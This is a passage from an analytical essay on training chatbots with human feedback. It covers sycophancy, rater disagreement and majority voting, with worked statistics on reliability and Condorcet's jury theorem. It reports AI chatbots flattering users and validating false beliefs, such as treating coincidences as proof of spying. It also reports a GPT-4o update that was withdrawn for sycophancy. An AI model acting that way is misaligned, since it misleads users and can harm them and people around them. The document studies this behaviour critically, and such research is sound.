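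The last column also includes cases that began with only moderate potential. Risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common reason was that Claude validated what they already thought, for example by treating coincidences as proof that someone was spying on them. Claude rarely made things up. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answer.

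Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for the whole set, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it does not simply reflect users rating conversations about relationships more generously.

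Approval fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. These signs often included regret, which meant the user had noticed the harm, as with the users who disowned messages that Claude had drafted. Approval stayed above average when the signs showed that users had adopted false beliefs. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may feel grateful for the help in uncovering it.

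This contrast fits the mechanism well, but the method makes it sharper. The researchers recognised regret from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. This bias does not affect the above-average approval for conversations that had only the potential for distortion, because the researchers graded potential without relying on signs of regret or gratitude. They also did not follow the same person from early approval to later regret.

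### Whether a reward model shares the preference

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited Claude to take over, by asking what to do or presenting a claim to confirm. The team kept the 360 most likely to produce what they called a disempowering reply. For example, when a user asks Claude to settle a question of values, a reply counts as disempowering if it gives a direct verdict instead of asking what matters to the user.

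Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. The researchers used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of N replies (best-of-N sampling) and checked how often the selected reply was disempowering. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, because the winner is chosen from more replies. For comparison, they also used two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and one that always looked for them.

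Suppose that half of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering. Given eight independent replies, a selector that avoids disempowering replies whenever it can will pick one only if all eight are disempowering, which has a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. A selector whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment picks a disempowering reply half the time, however many replies it can choose from. The standard reward model behaved much more like the second selector, since its rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the number of replies grew.

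This reward model therefore did not clearly favor such replies, even though users liked the conversations. But it did not discourage the replies either, so training on its scores would do little to stop a policy that already writes them. The test used artificial prompts and a noisy grader, Opus, which sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

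### When OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when training rewards users' approval more directly. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

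A small change in weights can reverse a choice. Suppose the main signal scores reply B 2 points above A, while the thumbs signal scores A 3 points above B. If the main signal has weight w and the thumbs signal has weight 1 − w, B wins only when 2w > 3(1 − w), or w > 0.6. Lowering w from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore changes what the policy learns to do, from warning the user about the savings to praising the plan.

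The update did well in standard evaluations and in the trial with users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Before withdrawing the update, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

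OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs data contributed relative to the other changes. The update soon met a public backlash for being too sycophantic, which complicates the idea that users cannot see through flattery. People can evidently object to flattery when it is blatant, or when they have seen enough of it, even if a short trial produces good ratings.

### Objections to the evidence

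Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic warns that its ratings probably over-represent both very good and very bad experiences. This can distort comparisons between groups of conversations. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with ordinary conversations and 60% with emotional ones. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, 60% of those ratings will be thumbs-up. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate emotional conversations, the thumbs-up share will be (2 × 0.6)/(2 × 0.6 + 0.4), or 75%. Emotional conversations would then seem more popular even though the same share of users was satisfied with each kind.

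The experiments by Cheng and colleagues largely avoid self-selection, because people were randomly assigned a reply and everyone in the final samples gave a rating. When a developer trains on thumbs data, self-selection affects training as well as measurement, because the policy learns from the people who click, whether or not they resemble everyone else.

The Claude data also do not show how users would have rated a different reply. A user who liked a conversation in which Claude confirmed a suspicion might have liked a gentle challenge even more. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so it does not show which reply led to it. Experiments can compare replies directly, but only the ones they include. Cheng and colleagues compared support with outright disapproval, so their results leave open whether people would still prefer flattery to the tactful honesty a good friend would often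 offer.

Conversations with the potential to cause harm often don't cause it. Sharma and colleagues make a comparison with doctors, who have great power over a patient's beliefs and choices and usually use it well. Going by the frequencies that they and Anthropic report, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that a distortion had happened. For actions, it was about one in fifty. These shares are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to mention it. But they are a reason not to treat every approving rating of a conversation with this potential as a mistake.

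Some users may have good reasons to let an AI decide or to want simple reassurance. Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes hand over authority willingly, and that high approval could reflect a lasting wish to do so. Someone with little time may be happy to send a message Claude wrote, as long as it says what they mean. A user may also be right to give a thumbs-up to a comforting reply after a bad day. An expert in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says validation can help people acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages risky behaviour.

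### Who decides what is in a user's interest

Anyone who describes an approving user as mistaken risks paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The user may know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it anyway. Researchers and companies also have their own ideas of a good life. Cheng and colleagues drew on American participants and judgements from a Reddit forum, and caution that cultures with different norms might see the same replies differently. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. An AI that replaces a user's judgement with its own may therefore disempower that user, even if it is meant to help.

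The objection is strongest when the facts are clear and only values are in dispute. If the user with the savings understands the odds and still puts loyalty to a friend first, approving of reply A is not a mistake. The objection is much weaker when the user is wrong about the facts. Telling someone how often such ventures fail leaves the choice with them and helps them act on their own values. The most clear-cut cases in the Claude data involve false beliefs like this. A person who wrongly believes that their family is spying on them, for example, cannot pursue their own aims well.

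The worry about paternalism also does not apply when a reply harms other people. A partner or friend in a quarrel with the user did not rate the reply, and may suffer if the user decides not to apologise. That possible harm is a reason to distrust the rating even if the user is content with the result.

A developer cannot avoid the problem by training on the replies users rate highly, because some users' ratings shape the replies everyone receives, including people who would rather hear criticism. If the developer doesn't reward flattery, users can still ask for encouragement. Refusing those requests would restrict their choice much more.

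Letting users choose is a partial answer. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. Lee favours letting people set how much a chatbot challenges them, and having it agree less by default in counselling or when a decision is at stake. This respects users, but the appeal of validation could influence their choice of setting too. It might work better if people chose before they had a quarrel they wanted to win. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, putting their immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

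Hindsight feedback, a rating the user gives after seeing the consequences, would let people judge advice by their own standards. It would work best for harms they eventually notice, such as a message they wish they had not sent. It would help less with false beliefs. The Claude users who had adopted one sometimes ended relationships or lost money because of it, but most still believed it and expressed no regret.

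## What disagreement between raters shows, and what it hides

A developer can easily check whether raters agreed about a piece of savings advice, even though nobody may ever learn whether the advice was good. This agreement is called reliability. High reliability suggests that another group from the same pool would give similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Low reliability is ambiguous too, because it can result from careless clicking, different levels of strictness or real differences of outlook.

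### Two measures of agreement

When several raters score the same replies on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

Each V is a variance, a measure of spread. V_replies is how much the average score varies from reply to reply. V_raters is how much raters differ in strictness. V_rest covers everything else, including slips and cases where raters rank the replies differently. An ICC of 1 means the score depends only on the reply, and an ICC near 0 means it depends almost entirely on the rater and chance. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

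Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the typical gap between two scores for the same reply. The expected disagreement is the typical gap between two scores picked at random from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It is negative when two scores for the same reply are typically further apart than two random ones. By convention, researchers distrust data with an alpha below 0.67.

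A strict rater can lower both measures without disagreeing about which replies are better. Suppose one rater gives four replies scores of 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3, 2 and 3. The average squared gap on the same reply is 4, and the average squared gap between two scores picked at random is about 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.4. The ICC is 0.14, even though both raters put the replies in the same order. Subtracting each rater's own average from their scores, called centring, gives both raters −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and raises both measures to 1.

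The ICC also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose the disagreement between raters has a variance of 0.6. If the quality of the replies has a variance of 1.8, the ICC is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.6) = 0.75. If the replies are more alike, with a variance of 0.22, the ICC falls to 0.27, even though the raters are no worse.

### How raters can agree and be wrong

Both measures compare raters only with one another, so an error that everyone makes counts as agreement. To see how, we can split each score into three parts:

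score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error, such as extra points for a warm tone, is the same for every rater of a given reply. It makes some replies score consistently higher than others, so it adds to V_replies, the numerator of the ICC. In the invented figures below, true quality has a variance of 1 and individual error has a variance of 2. The last column adds a shared error that has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to quality.

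| | No shared error | With shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater (ICC) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of the average of nine raters | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Correlation of that average with true quality | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The shared error makes the raters look much more reliable but makes their average much less accurate. A developer who saw only the first two rows would prefer the worse labels, and would need an outside check to get the third row.

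### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Psychiatrists' judgments of replies about mental health are a good test of whether training and expertise produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answer 90 invented user messages. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders, ADHD and other subjects, and varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it.

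Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings. The table shows how well they agreed, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
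| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

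Agreement was poor on every factor. With all the ratings pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the items the psychiatrists scored.

Raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. The distance was 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.46. The paper's summary ranks suicide and self-harm highest, but hallucinations are slightly higher in its detailed figures. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), though it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

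After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist and found three different outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed safe replies even if they offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could make them close the chat. Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows very little about who is reading.

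These outlooks help explain the scores for boundaries. Rater C gave high marks only when the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself, as the example with four replies shows. Jafari and colleagues read the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but their other figures fit a difference in strictness better. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. When A gave any other score, C still gave a 2 about 89% of the time, so C's score hardly depended on A's.

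The scoring guide may also have caused part of the dispute. To earn a 4 for boundaries, a reply had to state its role clearly and recommend professional care where needed. Rater A gave credit for the recommendation, while Rater C looked for the statement of role. Scoring the two separately might have shown that the raters agreed on what each reply contained and differed only on how much each element mattered.

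The paper is inconsistent about what a high harm score means. In its scoring guide, 1 means likely death or irreversible harm and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The methods section also treats 5 as the best score, but the results section treats higher scores as meaning more harm. On that reading, the paper concludes that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did.

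The scoring guide is probably right, because it was on screen during the ratings. All three psychiatrists also averaged about 4 or more on the harm factors. If high scores meant danger, they would have thought the typical reply seriously dangerous, which does not fit A's generous marks or A's account of passing replies that did no active harm. If 5 means safe, C thought the replies less dangerous than A and B did, but also less empathetic. That view is coherent, but it is not the one the paper attributes to C.

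### Whether more psychiatrists would help

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither combining the ratings nor recruiting more raters can resolve this kind of disagreement. Whether they are right depends on how the raters differ.

A developer can remove a constant difference in strictness by subtracting each rater's average from their scores, but this has to be done separately for each factor. Across all factors, A's scores averaged 0.55 points higher than C's. Adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would still leave a gap of more than a point on boundaries. On severity of harm, where C was already 0.41 points above A, it would widen the gap to 0.96. Constant strictness matters even less when raters compare two replies, because a rater who marks both down by a point still prefers the same one.

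Centring can also remove important information about a rater's standards. C's low scores for boundaries reflect the standard that a chatbot must say what it is. The psychiatrists disagree about that standard, so subtracting it doesn't tell the developer which replies are safe enough to release.

When raters rank the replies differently, centring does not help. The study contains some evidence that its raters did. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while Rater A's were less so (0.40). Subtracting a constant from a rater's scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so A and B must differ in more than strictness. But some of that difference could be random. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how closely their scores would have matched if they had rated the same replies again a month later.

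More raters do make the average more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater has reliability R:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With the pooled ICC of 0.269, the formula gives three raters a combined reliability of 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure in the paper. Eight raters would reach just under 0.75, and nine would reach 0.77, which is excellent by the usual guideline. On boundaries, where R is 0.087, reaching 0.75 would take 32 raters. These numbers are rough because the formula assumes that the new psychiatrists would resemble the first three, who are too few to represent a profession.

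Even if the average were stable, it could still be wrong. Suppose two thirds of psychiatrists rate a reply 4 for boundaries because it recommends a doctor, and one third rate it 2 because it never says it is an AI. A large panel's average will be close to 3.3, and so will a second large panel's. That number describes the mix of opinions in the profession. It doesn't measure whether people in distress are better off when a chatbot reminds them that it is an AI, which is partly a factual question that a trial with users could investigate. The claim by Jafari and colleagues is therefore too strong as a point about reliability, but right as a point about which outlook should prevail.

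They also recommend closer human review of replies on which the experts disagree. This would work well for those replies, but if all three experts overlook the same danger, their scores will match and the reply will not be flagged.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Comparing raters with one another cannot show whether each rater has a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for settled opinions by comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ratings or their ratings of similar items. They distinguish four things that a rating may reflect.

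| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example from the data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
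| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Research on constructed preferences has shown that people choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate.

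The examples in the table come from PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. It contained 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers do not show how common each type is. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they predictably classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

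The second dataset was PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent apart from their wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

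Two of these pairs show why such instability only sometimes cancels out. One pair was about finding weaknesses in an app, and 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. They erred in both directions, so the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair was about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor. A similar share of people, 24%, gave the two versions very different ratings, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The version with the lower average mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded more like ordinary engineering. If the two requests really are equivalent, that wording led raters to underestimate the danger, and a larger panel would make the same mistake.

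### Whether consistent raters are more accurate

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how consistently each person rated requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if their ratings were grouped at random

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. People below the median ratio rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for inconsistency in advance.

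The paper's detailed results suggest that removing the less consistent people has smaller effects than its headline figures of 18.6% of verdicts and 13.2 points. The 13.2 points is the gap between two equal halves of the group, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five people at random and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together that makes 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine the two counts. Even 11.3% would be a large effect for a choice about which raters to keep.

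It is less clear that the remaining labels are more accurate. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on the same subject that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who reads each one carefully should rate them very differently.

Suppose a theme about weapons and a theme about privacy each contain five requests, ranging from innocent to dangerous. One rater judges each request by its content and gives scores of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 in both themes. This rater's ratio is close to 1, which counts as inconsistent. Another rater reacts only to the subject and gives every weapons request about 90 and every privacy request about 20. This rater's ratio is close to 0, which counts as highly consistent, even though the rater cannot tell a question about gun laws from a request for help with smuggling.

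Real raters will be less extreme, and some with a high ratio may have been answering at random, but the measure cannot distinguish them from careful readers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering by this measure produces better reward models.

A better test would use mistakes that do not depend on the ratio. The researchers identified four pairs of requests in which one was clearly worse, such as a mild and a graphic description of children abusing a cat. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the worse request more than 15 points less harmful. If people with low ratios made fewer of these errors, that would be some evidence that they are better judges as well as stricter ones. Without such a check, filtering could replace one group's threshold for harm with another's. The remaining raters would then miss fewer dangers but label more innocent questions as harmful.

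### Disagreement between groups

When chatbots were much weaker, researchers were already studying whether raters' backgrounds affect safety labels. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, from several ethnic and age groups, to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team dropped 19 raters for poor work. Some had worked suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label, so they would have looked perfectly consistent in a repeat test.

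The remaining 104 people rated every conversation, far more than the usual three to five raters. Raters counted a conversation as unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability measure, but White raters did by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

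A follow-up analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that ethnicity made a difference only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The votes do not show why these groups differed. Some raters may miss an insult because they have never come across it, or both groups may understand it equally well but disagree about how serious it is.

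In PluriHarms, people's backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. The gap is partly due to how varied the requests were, which left a smaller share of the variation for differences between people to explain. But a panel that mirrors the population will still contain much disagreement that demographic categories do not explain.

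The most important disagreement in DICES was between the raters and the trust and safety specialists. One specialist had labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The specialists disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, or about 105, the specialists judged the conversation unsafe and the majority of raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4%.

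If the specialists were right, most of a large and diverse group missed the problem in almost a third of the conversations. Poor attention doesn't obviously explain this, since the team had removed the careless raters and a single yes was enough to count as unsafe. But the specialists also wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy more strictly rather than seeing dangers that others overlooked. The majority verdict also hides how close the vote was. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters called unsafe would be recorded as safe, just like one that no rater called unsafe.

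PluriHarms suggests that many raters may discount psychological and social harm. After the researchers accounted for other features of the requests, raters gave higher harm ratings to those involving danger to children, self-harm or crime, and tended to give lower ones to those involving psychological or social harm. Raters may have good reasons to put physical danger first. But flattery does psychological and social damage, to a person's judgement and relationships, and if raters of every background underrate such harm, their labels will agree and comparing them won't reveal the error.

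## When adding raters helps and when it makes errors worse

Developers often ask several people to judge the same reply and keep the majority verdict. This protects well against random mistakes, which rarely affect most of a group at once. But when raters tend to make the same error, the majority is wrong more often than a single rater.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the central result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every rater has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. The raters are also independent, so learning that one of them was right would not change the odds for another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as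 the group grows, and it approaches certainty. (The number of raters is odd, to avoid ties.)

With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. The same counting for larger groups gives the figures below. The last column is for raters who are each more likely to be wrong than right.

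| Raters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

Adding two raters to a single rater shows why the two columns move in opposite directions. The majority verdict changes only if both new raters disagree with the first. When p = 0.6, they correct a mistaken first rater 0.4 × 0.6² = 14.4% of the time and overrule a correct one 0.6 × 0.4² = 9.6% of the time, so accuracy rises by 4.8 percentage points. When p = 0.4, the two percentages swap and accuracy falls by 4.8 points.

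The savings pair belongs in the last column, because only 40% of raters choose the better reply, B. One random rater gives the right label 40% of the time, but the majority of eleven raters is right less than 25% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper bound for larger groups. When the probability p that a rater is right is below one half, the majority of n raters is right with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²). With 231 raters and p = 0.4, that is less than 1%.

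The theorem applies only if there is a right answer before anyone votes. When raters differ only in their values, p has no clear meaning.

Raters who work alone may still make the same errors, because they read the same reply under the same instructions. If the reply's confident tone misleads one rater, it will probably mislead others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and warns against assuming that votes are independent merely because voters don't affect each other.

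If we consider each item separately, the independence assumption may well hold, because the reply's tone and gaps are fixed and only differences between raters remain. But adding raters then helps only if p, the probability that a rater is right, exceeds one half for that item, and on a misleading item it won't. Raters can therefore look competent across a whole dataset while most of them are wrong about certain items.

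### Easy and hard items

Suppose 80% of the items in a dataset are easy, and each rater judges each one correctly with probability 0.8. The other 20% are hard, perhaps because the harmful reply is warm and well written, and each rater is right with probability 0.3. Raters judge each item independently of one another.

| Raters per item | Easy items right | Hard items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
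| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 80.6% |

Going from one rater to five raises overall accuracy by 8.6 points but nearly halves accuracy on the hard items. Accuracy on the easy items rises by 14.2 points, which adds 11.4 points to the average because they make up four fifths of the data. Accuracy on the hard items falls by 13.7 points, but this lowers the average by only 2.7. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy would conclude that the extra raters were worth the money.

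That conclusion could be wrong if some mistakes do more damage than others. Five raters do worse overall than one when a wrong label on a hard item does more than about 4.2 times as much damage as one on an easy item. For instance, easy items might concern clumsy phrasing, and hard ones bad medical advice.

A later version of the jury theorem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for misleading items. It requires raters' accuracy to be 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and so on for every pair equally far from one half. Overall accuracy then never falls as raters join, but it cannot exceed the share of items on which raters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are evenly split. The example above fails even this weaker condition because it has items at 0.3 and none at 0.7. Its overall accuracy peaks at about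 80.7% with 13 raters, then falls slowly towards 80% as the last correct verdicts on hard items disappear.

Unanimous verdicts are wrong more often than one might expect. In this example, all five raters agree on about 30% of items, and 11.4% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the raters were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent across all items, only 1.4% would be wrong. Nearly all of the unanimous mistakes are on hard items.

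The DICES conversations may be a real example. If the specialists were right about the conversations that most raters rated safe, recruiting another hundred people from the same population would mostly have confirmed the mistake.

### Averages of scores

Numerical scores behave differently from votes. As before, rater i's score for a reply is the sum of its true quality q, a shared error b (the bias) and an individual error eᵢ:

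score = q + b + eᵢ

The individual error averages zero over the pool of possible raters, has variance v, and is independent from one rater to the next. The average score of n raters misses the truth by b + ē, where ē is the average of their individual errors. Squaring this gives b² + 2bē + ē². On average the middle term is zero, because ē averages zero, and the last term is v/n, because averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. So

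mean squared error = b² + v/n

Adding raters shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The table uses v = 1 and compares raters who share a bias of half a point with unbiased raters.

| Raters | Squared error with b = 0.5 | Squared error with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Four unbiased raters do slightly better here than a hundred biased ones. A developer with biased raters soon gains more accuracy by spending money on reducing the bias than by spending it on extra scores.

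The review *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) notes that a group's average is never further from the truth than its members are on average, whereas a majority vote can do much worse than one person picked at random. The formula is consistent with the claim about averages, since b² + v/n is never larger than b² + v. When scores are averaged, extra raters eventually stop helping, but they don't increase the expected squared error.

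The advantage of adding raters can vanish when a developer uses the scores to choose between replies. Suppose reply B is half a point better than reply A, but raters share a liking for warmth that moves the comparison one point in A's favour. On average they put A ahead by half a point, and individual raters' gaps vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. One rater then puts B ahead 40% of the time, the average of 25 raters does so 11% of the time, and the average of 100 does so 0.6% of the time. The mean squared error in the estimated gap falls from 5 to 1.16 and then to 1.04. Adding raters therefore makes the estimate more accurate but the choice of reply worse, because the estimate settles closer to a half-point lead for A.

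### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The formula for scores treats one item at a time. Across many items, a shared error that differs from item to item appears as a correlation between raters' errors: when one rater scores a reply too high, the others tend to as well. If each rater's error has variance v and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n raters has error variance

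v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Dividing v by this gives the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The same formula reduced 1,000 stressed raters to about 48 independent ones, but here it applies to a whole pool instead of separate groups. If ρ = 0.1, a hundred raters are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about nine, independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and no panel can exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

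Raters can easily exceed a correlation of 0.1 without communicating. In the example with easy and hard items, the correlation between whether one rater is right and whether another is right is 0.19, only because both find the same items hard.

The effective number of raters does not account for errors that are the same on every item, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together. If all raters score every reply one point too high and otherwise err independently, ρ is zero and the effective number equals the actual number of raters, even though their scores are one point too high on average.

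The other difficulty is that ρ has to measure the correlation between raters' errors, but their verdicts can also be correlated because the raters are good. Two careful people will both approve most sound replies and reject most harmful ones. If a developer counted this agreement as shared error, the best raters would look redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with repeated judgements by AI models, avoids the problem by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. That requires knowing which answers are correct, so a developer who has only the votes cannot calculate the effective number either.

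### Evidence from panels of AI models

Researchers have measured correlated errors in detail for panels of AI models. The arithmetic of voting is the same for models and people, but these panels are only an analogy for human raters, because models learn from much of the same text and may share more mistakes than people do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help.

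The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the majority vote beat a typical member by almost ten points. Only the best member scored higher than the vote, and the researchers needed the answer key to identify it. Adding weaker raters to a strong one can lower accuracy even when all of them are independent and better than chance. For example, if two raters who are each right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time.

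Manrique and colleagues also report that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the panel collectively knew the answers. But with four options per question, 15 independent random guessers would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of what the panel knew. Some apparent shared errors also came from flaws in the test, such as questions about a document that the models had not received.

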